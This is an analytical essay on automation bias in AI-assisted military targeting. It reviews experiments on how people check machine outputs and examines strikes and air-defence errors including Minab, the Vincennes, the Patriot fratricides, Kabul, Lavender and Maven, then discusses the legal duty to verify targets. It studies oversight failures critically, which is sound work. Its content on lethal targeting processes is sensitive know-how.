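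Professional pilots can make a similar mistake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions after a flight scenario were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A log showing that an analyst opened an image is therefore weak evidence that the analyst checked the target, and the analyst's sincere account may not be much better.

Students were much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the computer fail. Half of the 88 students saw it make a mistake at the start of the session, and only two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. The first group's trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything. A force could easily copy this by planting errors in training, but the experiment lasted hours and doesn't show whether the effect would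 survive months of correct labels.

Feeling responsible may matter too. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the careful pilots may have been people who already tended to feel responsible.

### Status or recommendation

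An aid can report what it has found, such as ice on the tail (*status information*), or recommend what to do about it. Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, compared the two in a simulated aircraft identification task. Both helped when they were correct. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered least among people who had received only status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found much the same in a simulated command-and-control task. According to Manzey and colleagues, decisions were less accurate with wrong advice than with no aid, and the loss was greatest when the aid recommended a specific choice. They also describe a 2001 experiment in which pilots followed wrong advice about icing even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Again, recommendations did more harm than status information.

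These results support part of the outputs position, because they show that the form of an output affects how much damage its errors do. But status information can also mislead people. In the life-support experiment, one group saw only a diagnosis, another also saw a list of recommended repairs, and for a third, the computer carried out the repairs once the student agreed. In these groups, 43%, 50% and 36% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the differences were not significant. In targeting, removing a recommendation such as "strike it with the nearest aircraft" would not protect an operator from wrong status information, such as a mistaken "rocket launcher" label.

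An output can also make people more or less likely to look at the evidence. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 students wearing augmented-reality headsets to find one of 48 toy-block objects in a room. The students studied a picture of the object for five seconds and then searched, with or without help. One kind of help was an arrow pointing to the object. Another was a copy of the picture that stayed in view for comparison.

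For half the students, a look-alike replaced the object in 17% of the searches. In those searches, the arrow pointed to the look-alike, and the correct response was to report that the object was missing.

| Help | Correct when the object was there | Correct when only a look-alike was there | Average time to reject the look-alike | Average time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 41 seconds | 11 seconds |
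| Picture | 80% | 43% | 52 seconds | 38 seconds |

The look-alike was in plain sight, but people with the arrow rarely rejected it. Memory accounts for some of the difference, because they had to compare the object with a picture they could no longer see. Each person also encountered only two look-alikes with each kind of help, so the percentages are rough. Still, the times suggest that most people with the arrow barely checked. Those who rejected the look-alike took nearly four times as long as those who accepted it. A crew expected to approve a target in about ten seconds may therefore have no real chance to disagree.

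The picture led to better checking, but people who had it took longer than people with no help at all, which defeats much of the purpose of a detector. A yellow box on a satellite image is more like the arrow, since it shows the analyst where to look but not what a real launcher looks like.

### When checking data helps

The experiments so far concern people who trust a machine too much. Access to the underlying data can also help people who trust it too little, and the results for them are better. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people using a simulated chemical plant. An alarm warned of faulty containers while the participants were busy with other work. The share of alarms that were genuine ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

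In the first experiment, people had nothing to check the alarm against. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were genuine, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than nine in ten of them. This was sensible, because if only 30% of alarms are genuine, someone who ignores them all will be right 70% of the time, and nobody can do better without further evidence. Others answered some alarms and ignored the rest, which was a worse strategy. In the 30% group, they answered 47% of the alarms on average, so if they were picking at random, they would have been right only about half the time.

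These participants were in the same position as an operator who sees only a label and a score, and their best choice was also a fixed rule.

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check each one against raw data. The benefit remained in the third experiment, which made checking more laborious. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did change how people responded, so moderate effort may discourage checking less than competing work does. The life-support experiment is consistent with this, since students opened 98% of the necessary readings for the easiest faults and 91% for the hardest.

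### Evidence the machine never had

A plant's raw data can reveal a false alarm, but the strongest argument for independent access is that it can give operators facts the machine did not use. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the chance of various diseases. They always saw the X-ray, and in some cases also the AI's predictions, the patient's history or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, while the AI had used only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the answers of a panel of expert radiologists.

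The patient's history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The predictions raised the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident but lowered it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the disappointing result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions, which is the reverse of automation bias. They also showed correlation neglect, treating the predictions as independent of what they had already seen in the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes could be corrected, it would be better to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist helped by the AI.

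This is the best experimental support for the access position so far. Skilled people made better judgments when they had new information, but a machine output that included probabilities did not improve their judgments on average. For a targeting analyst, the equivalent of the patient's history might be a scout's report or a record of who rents the warehouse.

The experiment also didn't test whether the radiologists would seek out the history, because it appeared on their screens without their having to request it or interrupt other work. It therefore shows that such evidence is useful once delivered, but not that a busy officer would go and get it.

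### When the machine is better than the person

Many other experiments have tested whether a person and an AI do better together than apart. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 of them, with 370 measured effects. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That gap was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

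Later results mostly fit this pattern, including the very small gain that Xu and colleagues got from combining volunteers with a language model. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) studied 18 graduate students who had up to nine seconds to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in an X-ray of a bag. A program marked suspicious items and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

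Zhou measured how well students distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones, regardless of how readily they raised the alarm. With simple "danger" or "safe" messages, the students outperformed the least reliable program by about 70%, the middle one by 41% and the best by 11%. When the best program also showed whether each message was certain, the students did worse than the program alone.

Each group had only six students, so these figures could easily change in a larger study. Zhou was testing whether people improve on a machine but excluded one participant for being less accurate than the program, so the figures probably also overstate how well the students did.

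The gain shrinks partly because people look less carefully when a machine is usually right. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had online participants search cluttered images for a letter T among similar shapes. Without help, participants were right 79% of the time. Simulated detectors with accuracies from 50% to 95% all helped. But the better the detector was, the faster people answered and the fewer of its mistakes they caught.

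Participants found it harder to notice a target the detector had missed than an object it had wrongly marked. They had to search the whole picture for a missed target, whereas a wrong box showed them where to look. They often failed to find more than half of the targets the detector had missed.

This is partly reassuring for a strike. If the software draws a box around a crane truck and labels it a launcher, the analyst at least has the truck in view. But if the software fails to mark a family in the yard, the error is more like a missed target, and the analyst is less likely to see them.

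Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting detectors to mark more objects, arguing that people can easily dismiss false marks. That makes sense for nuclear inspectors, the users they had in mind, who can ask a colleague about a doubtful building. It is riskier for a targeting cell, where a false mark that nobody dismisses may lead to a strike on a civilian vehicle.

These findings mostly concern people who look at what the machine has already examined, rather than people with a separate source such as the patient's history. They seem to favour letting a very good detector work alone, but that may not hold when the operator has such a source.

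### Who checks well

Whether a person can use the evidence well depends on skill. Gastelum and colleagues also asked people to find nuclear cooling towers in photographs, with a detector that was right 80% of the time. When the detector was wrong, online participants did worse than they would have without it. A small group of nuclear specialists did no worse when it was wrong, and still did better when it was right.

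Such skill is narrow. Gastelum and colleagues expect even experienced inspectors to decide more like novices when they face unfamiliar equipment. The same is probably true of analysts who face unfamiliar sensors. An analyst who has spent ten years on daylight photographs can check a detector's labels on those, but may be unable to check them on a radar image, where a truck is a cluster of bright spots. Being able to open the radar image would then not help the analyst decide whether the labels are right.

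Experience with AI has a less straightforward effect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make new operators trust AI more than no training would. But the participants were members of the public, and soldiers who work with a system every day may learn its weaknesses in ways a survey can't capture.

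Attitudes to AI also matter. In a 2026 study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces and asked which were real and which were computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with a more favourable view of AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Trust in other people had no such effect on those who thought the guidance was human.

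Even so, the participants were selective about which guidance they followed. Their average scores imply that they went along with about 30 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17 of the 40 wrong ones. They could be selective because they could see the face when they decided.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it was. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed both their identifications and their decisions to kill in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

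Although the participants had reached their own view before they heard the robot's, they could check the robot's answer only against their memory of a brief image. An analyst who has studied an image of a launcher, closed it and then sees a contrary label may be just as easy to sway. This study differed from that of Pearson and colleagues in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

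### Is unused evidence a design fault?

Supporters of independent access have a good answer to experiments in which people ignored the evidence. They can argue that people hardly have access to a reading if they must click to see it in the middle of another task. On this view, the interface is at fault, and the experiments don't measure the value of the evidence.

The objection is right that the other evidence is valuable. Thirteen of the 14 students who had no computer diagnosis found the fault from the same readings that many of the others misread or missed. People also checked better when some conditions changed, such as when they had the picture in the headset or experienced a failure early on. In another experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, the computer waited for a fixed time before acting so that the operator could veto its plan. These operators spent longer checking its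 diagnoses than those who had to carry out the repairs themselves, because agreeing quickly would not have shortened the wait. A similar pause before a strike on a parked launcher would have little downside in many cases.

But better design won't make every kind of access effective. Eleven students in the life-support experiment opened all the right readings but didn't notice what they showed. The picture in the headset more than tripled the share of look-alikes that people rejected, but they still accepted more than half. A force that counts independent access as a safeguard would need to measure how many planted errors its crews catch at their normal pace and workload.

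An analyst would probably do well on such a test if they work mainly on daylight images, have several minutes for each one and can open a second source on the same screen. A commander approving hundreds of records a day probably would not, even with every image one click away. The commander has less time and more competing work, may not be able to read the sensor data, and sees the evidence only after the machine and the analyst have both interpreted it.

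The order is the easiest of these to change. The interface can hide the label until the analyst has given an opinion. Holbrook and colleagues' results suggest that it should also keep the evidence on the screen afterwards, so that an analyst who disagrees with the machine can look again.

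## What do past strikes and air-defence errors show?

Researchers planted the errors in those experiments, so they knew what a careful participant could have found. After a real strike, investigators have to reconstruct what the system reported, what other evidence existed, whether the people deciding could access it, and whether they used it. The answers vary a lot from case to case, and some support relying on the machine.

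The public hears mostly about strikes that went wrong. When an analyst opens an image, sees children in a yard and takes the target off the list, that decision usually leaves no public record. The known cases can therefore show how checks fail, but not how often they work.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. By most accounts, about 120 children died, and counts of the total dead range from about 150 to 182. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside it. Air Force Times reports that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall appeared between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

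The Pentagon had not released its investigation as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American officials have said little on the record. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and that President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made." The fullest official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information, so it presumably never saw the targeting files.

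Nearly everything known about the targeting itself comes from anonymous sources. The New York Times (2026) spoke in March to people who knew the investigation's preliminary findings. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN in July, relies on unnamed sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report, and Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites two sources for the preliminary finding. These accounts are consistent, but they may not be independent, because several journalists could have spoken to the same few officials.

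| Evidence about the building | What reportedly happened to it before the strike | Account |
|---|---|---|
| A Defense Intelligence Agency label marking it as a military target | Officers at Central Command used the agency's data to set the coordinates | The New York Times |
| Database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date | Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" | Cohen |
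| An analyst's note from 2019 that the site had changed | It stayed in a tool with no link to the targeting database | The Decoder |
| Satellite images showing separate entrances, painted walls and a football pitch | Staff reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the database | The Decoder and Torpey |
| The school's website and its entry on Google Maps | Neither led anyone to remove the site from the target list | Torpey |

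Staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) similarly cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. But no account suggests that a vision program misclassified a school as a naval building. People had listed the building as military, probably correctly at the time, and the listing remained after it was no longer accurate. A more accurate detector would have made no difference unless someone had run it on a newer image and compared the result with the listing. The Minab case therefore shows much more about the provenance of target data than about machine perception.

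Most of the evidence against the entry was available. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, officers are supposed to update them with satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Anyone with an internet connection could have found the school. The analyst's note was the exception. The targeting database dates from the 1980s, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. It still depends heavily on people typing in changes by hand, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A commander could have opened everything attached to the target and still not have seen the note.

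The pictures may have been good enough to show that the site was a school. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. Torpey reports that an image from 2018 already showed the football pitch, painted walls and playground markings. If both reports are right, the staff had a picture of a school and still accepted the label "naval base". That would resemble the life-support experiment, in which some students opened the right readings but did not notice what they showed.

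Haste is only part of the explanation. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day's strikes left less time for confirmation, but the building could not move, and the United States had been collecting intelligence on the base for years. In a July letter to the Pentagon, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, 25 senators demanded the investigation and pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. So, at least in principle, there was time to look at the site again before the first missile.

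The bypassed warnings are a problem for the view that better outputs can replace independent access. If CNN's sources are right, the database displayed warnings that its contents might be wrong, and people with the authority to ignore them did so. A supporter could reply that the warnings were poor. Nobody has said publicly how many targets carried one. If most of them did, a warning would hardly have helped a commander decide which target to check first, much like the alerts for unfamiliar images that flag nearly everything. A useful warning would have singled out an entry that nobody had confirmed since the wall was built.

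Some of Maven's users reportedly made the opposite mistake and read too much into the absence of a warning. According to Torpey, they expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, although it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because a program can do what its contract requires while its users believe it does more. Users who believe this have less reason to check the records themselves. This kind of automation bias leads to errors of omission.

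The reports disagree more about how much AI is to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they saw as a common human mistake in wartime. Albergotti (2026) goes further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, arguing that AI probably would not have made this mistake. The base would have been a "deliberate" target, selected by analysts long in advance, and people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Former officials did not know whether anyone requested one.

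Albergotti is right that the error came from people, who wrote the entry and failed to correct it. The claim that AI would have caught it is weaker. An AI-enabled platform handled the target and passed the error along because nobody had set it up to look for errors of that kind. Bloomberg's later report of overreliance is compatible with the earlier accounts, since people can make a mistake and then trust software too much to look for it. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts want targets compared automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Both camps could support that, since it would improve the machine's output by adding evidence from outside the military's records.

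A very similar error happened in 1999 without AI. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, the military planners had assumed the intelligence agency had verified the site. In both cases, people who could have checked the target seem to have assumed that someone else already had, because it was in the system. At Minab, commanders could have used the outdated entry itself to meet the House bill's requirement for a non-AI source.

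Target vetting is an optional process for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the same newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The military's civilian-protection teams, which had shrunk sharply, did not review the site.

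Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures could speed up such errors. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In this case, Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon still had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said Central Command had restricted the investigators' findings to a handful of officers, so crews still striking Iran could not use them.

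### When the machine had it right

At Minab the machine's output was wrong and the outside evidence was right, but nearly the reverse was true on the American cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides the ship's missiles. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty later recovered the system's recordings, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code.

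But members of the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship fired about seven minutes after take-off.

The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort what they saw. Aegis made this easier by showing altitude as a plain number, so an operator had to remember earlier numbers to know whether an aircraft was rising or falling. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the identification equipment aimed at the airport. Some later analysts suspect that the crew also confused the airliner with a distant aircraft that really was descending,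 because Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for that aircraft.

The captain's reports were not independent, because they came from people in one room who were using the same system and expected the same attack. Better evidence was available from the nearby frigate USS Sides, which also had the airliner on its radar and whose captain, David Carlson, did not consider it a threat. By Carlson's later account, the crew of the Sides assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had information they lacked, so they did not object. On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and another checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which was running late.

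This incident offers the strongest support for the outputs position. A display with an arrow showing whether the plane was climbing or descending might have saved the airliner, and demanding more evidence from the crew could have produced more of the same misreading. However, the system had the accurate information all along, and it also needed to be presented in a form that a frightened person could read correctly in a few seconds.

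### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery, a ground-based air-defence unit, shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the jet seemed to be flying at the battery. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

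The Patriot crew had almost nothing to check the classification against. British investigators concluded that the jet's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery did not have the codes for another identification mode. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture that other units shared. The investigators also thought the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course. Ten days later, another Patriot battery responded to a false missile track and shot down an American Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

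The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. A system that detected all nine missiles but mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile would have raised about 41 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms would have been correct. The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense against the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but much less sense when most of the aircraft overhead were friendly.

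Aegis can also fire automatically, but the Navy uses it differently. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how Aegis crews write detailed rules for which tracks the system may engage and how much human consent each engagement needs. They rehearse these rules before use, and someone stands ready to block a launch. Patriot crews in 2003 mostly supervised settings that they had less say in choosing. An Aegis crew on this model knows more than a Patriot crew about when the system is likely to be wrong, though it does not necessarily have more raw evidence.

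*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, argues that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex." According to the study, operators need three things: an understanding of how the system makes decisions and where its weaknesses are, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to scrutinise a particular decision. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked all three to some degree. A clear confidence score might have given them a reason to wait, but they could have learned whose aircraft it was only from a working transponder check or contact with other units.

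The contrast with the Navy is useful but limited, because the two services have different missions and a ship's crew stays with one system for longer. Good practice can lower the risk of misplaced trust but doesn't remove it, and Aegis crews have kept making mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, although both aviators survived.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

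On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, even though analysts had the full sensor feed that supporters of independent access often ask for. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and American forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews and analysts followed such a car for about eight hours, watched the driver and others load containers into it, and concluded that the containers held explosives. They held water, and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

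People watched the video and misread it, and no published account attributes the mistake to a machine's label. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new observations to an existing belief. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, but he thought a viewer would have noticed the child only by looking for one.

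The long surveillance probably made the analysts more confident than it should have. An aid worker is about as likely as a bomber to put containers in a car, so seeing Ahmadi do it should hardly have changed the odds that he was a bomber. Even ten such acts should not have changed them much. Hours of ambiguous video can still feel like strong evidence, because someone who already believes the car is a threat sees each ordinary stop as further confirmation.

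There was other evidence, some of it decisive. The New York Times later obtained security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace that showed him filling containers with water, and his employer could have explained who he was. The Americans were leaving the country and had few people outside the airport, so they could hardly have collected this evidence in time. CNN reported that the CIA warned of civilians nearby, including children, but only after the missile was in the air.

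Said recommended a "red team" whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation during the operation. Its members would have had the same video as everyone else, so they would not strictly have been an independent source. But they could have asked what an innocent man's day would look like from above, and noticed that it would look much like Ahmadi's.

### Twenty seconds per target

The access position has been official policy, at least on paper. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said the army used in Gaza. They said Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, based on signs such as patterns of communication. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected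 militants.

The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definition. But the officers said nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence behind a marking. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and said that a human in this role had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval.

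These statements about the check could all be true, because a rule can exist while staff ignore it. The army has not published records showing how long its analysts spent checking a target or how often they rejected one. The officers' accounts are detailed and largely consistent, but they come from one investigation and outsiders cannot test them.

If the 20-second figure is accurate, the check was only nominally independent. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked the wrong person because a phone had changed hands or because someone shared a militant's name. Confirming that the target was male would catch the mistake if a woman now had the phone, but not if the militant had given it to his brother. The sources also said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred markings, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved wider use. After that, the people in the process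 were applying a fixed rule that accepted about one error in ten cases, and software could have applied the same rule.

The number of names does not fully explain why the checks were so short. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes each, 60 analysts could finish in the same 26 days. An army as large as Israel's could probably have found 60 analysts if it had treated the checks as essential. Twenty minutes is enough to read a file and ask whether the phone still belongs to the man on the list. Finding fresh evidence on each person would be much harder, since it might take a drone or an informant.

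### Did early use of Maven change civilian harm?

Individual strikes cannot show whether AI makes targeting safer or more dangerous overall. Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia in a November 2026 Airwars investigation, which found no evidence of reduced harm. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, Shabibi writes that the software reached Somalia in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. The Intercept published the same article under a stronger title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

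The number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so an outsider can only compare what happened before and after it arrived. But in March 2017, around the time Maven arrived, the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia. The US military reported 35 strikes there in 2017 and 63 in 2019, so civilian deaths would have risen by 80% even if the average strike had killed the same number of civilians. A rise in recorded deaths per strike could also come from the looser rules or from fuller reporting by local journalists.

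The comparison is better evidence against the claim that Maven made targeting much safer. A large benefit should have been visible unless something else hid it, especially since developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. But Somalia may be a poor guide to other wars. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

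The study also cannot separate the software's effect from the effect of how people checked it. To do that, researchers would need records that only the military could supply. For each proposed target, including those that commanders rejected, the records would have to show Maven's output, which other sources the staff opened, and what investigators later found on the ground.

Maven's role in one strike is public. In October 2019, American forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. Human observers missed a vehicle on a nearby road, but Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military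 rejected his claim, and the Pentagon has never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it. No one had been watching the vehicle before the software found it, so there was probably very little other evidence to consult. A detector that finds what people miss will often produce targets like this, for which independent evidence still has to be collected.

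## Do law and morality require operators to check for themselves?

The commander at Barisha knew that a vehicle was on a road near the raid but knew very little about who was in it. Whether the attack was lawful depends partly on how much more the commander could have found out in the time available. The law of war has a rule on this, which its drafters wrote in the 1970s with scouts and aerial photographs in mind. Philosophers have also asked whether someone who approves a killing must have seen any of the evidence themselves.

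### The duty to verify

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, regards the duty to verify as customary law that binds everyone. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are civilian unless the information available indicates otherwise.

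The duty falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, not on every soldier involved. When Switzerland joined the protocol, it declared that the duty bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, though it later withdrew the declaration. It is harder to say who decides in a modern targeting cell. If an analyst accepts a label and a commander approves the resulting record along with several hundred others, both have probably decided something, and each may assume the other did the verifying.

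When Britain joined, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. An international protocol on incendiary weapons defines the word in nearly the same way, so its meaning is fairly settled. The duty therefore grows with the time and equipment a force has, and a staff planning a strike on a parked launcher must do much more to meet it than a missile-defence crew.

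Courts judge commanders by the information they had when they decided. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary. Later judges have required more than an honest belief. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Under this test, a commander who never opened a file he could easily have opened may have no excuse.

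Both camps could cite a 2000 report by a committee that advised the same tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. It added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures don't necessarily make them inadequate. Supporters of the outputs position want to judge a machine in much the same way.

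The committee also considered the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, because other people had given them the wrong target. If courts applied the same reasoning to a commander misled by a machine, nobody might be held responsible.

### Can a machine's output count as verification?

Article 57 does not require the person who decides on an attack to look at the target. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol accepts that people who plan a distant attack "cannot be expected to have personal knowledge of the objective." They will rely on reports, such as those from aerial reconnaissance and intelligence units. But the commentary says they must call for more information if they have even a slight doubt. It says they must also check seriously whether the information is accurate, partly because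 an enemy may set up fake targets.

If a photo interpreter's report can contribute to verification, a program's report can too, as long as a reasonable commander would rely on it. That commander would want to know how often the program had been wrong in similar conditions.

A harder problem arises when the same output both proposes the target and is supposed to verify it. Verifying a claim means testing it against something else. If a detector finds the launcher and a commander approves the strike because the score is 95%, the commander has believed the claim without testing it. Supporters of the outputs position can answer that developers already did the testing when they ran the detector on thousands of objects whose identity they knew.

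That is a good answer for a missile-defence crew. It is much weaker for the parked launcher, because the duty is to do everything feasible. If a scout could reach the warehouses within an hour and the launcher is unlikely to move, a commander who relies on the score alone has not met that duty. The more time a force has, the closer the law comes to the access position. The law never requires independent evidence that nobody could have obtained, but a commander who still has serious doubts after doing everything feasible should not attack.

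The law doesn't set a percentage for how sure a commander must be. Under Article 52 of the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not a military objective. Lawyers have never agreed whether a 10% chance of being wrong counts as doubt. A force that approves every target above 90% certainty has made a policy choice, and staff who see that cut-off every day could easily mistake it for the legal standard.

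### What governments have agreed to

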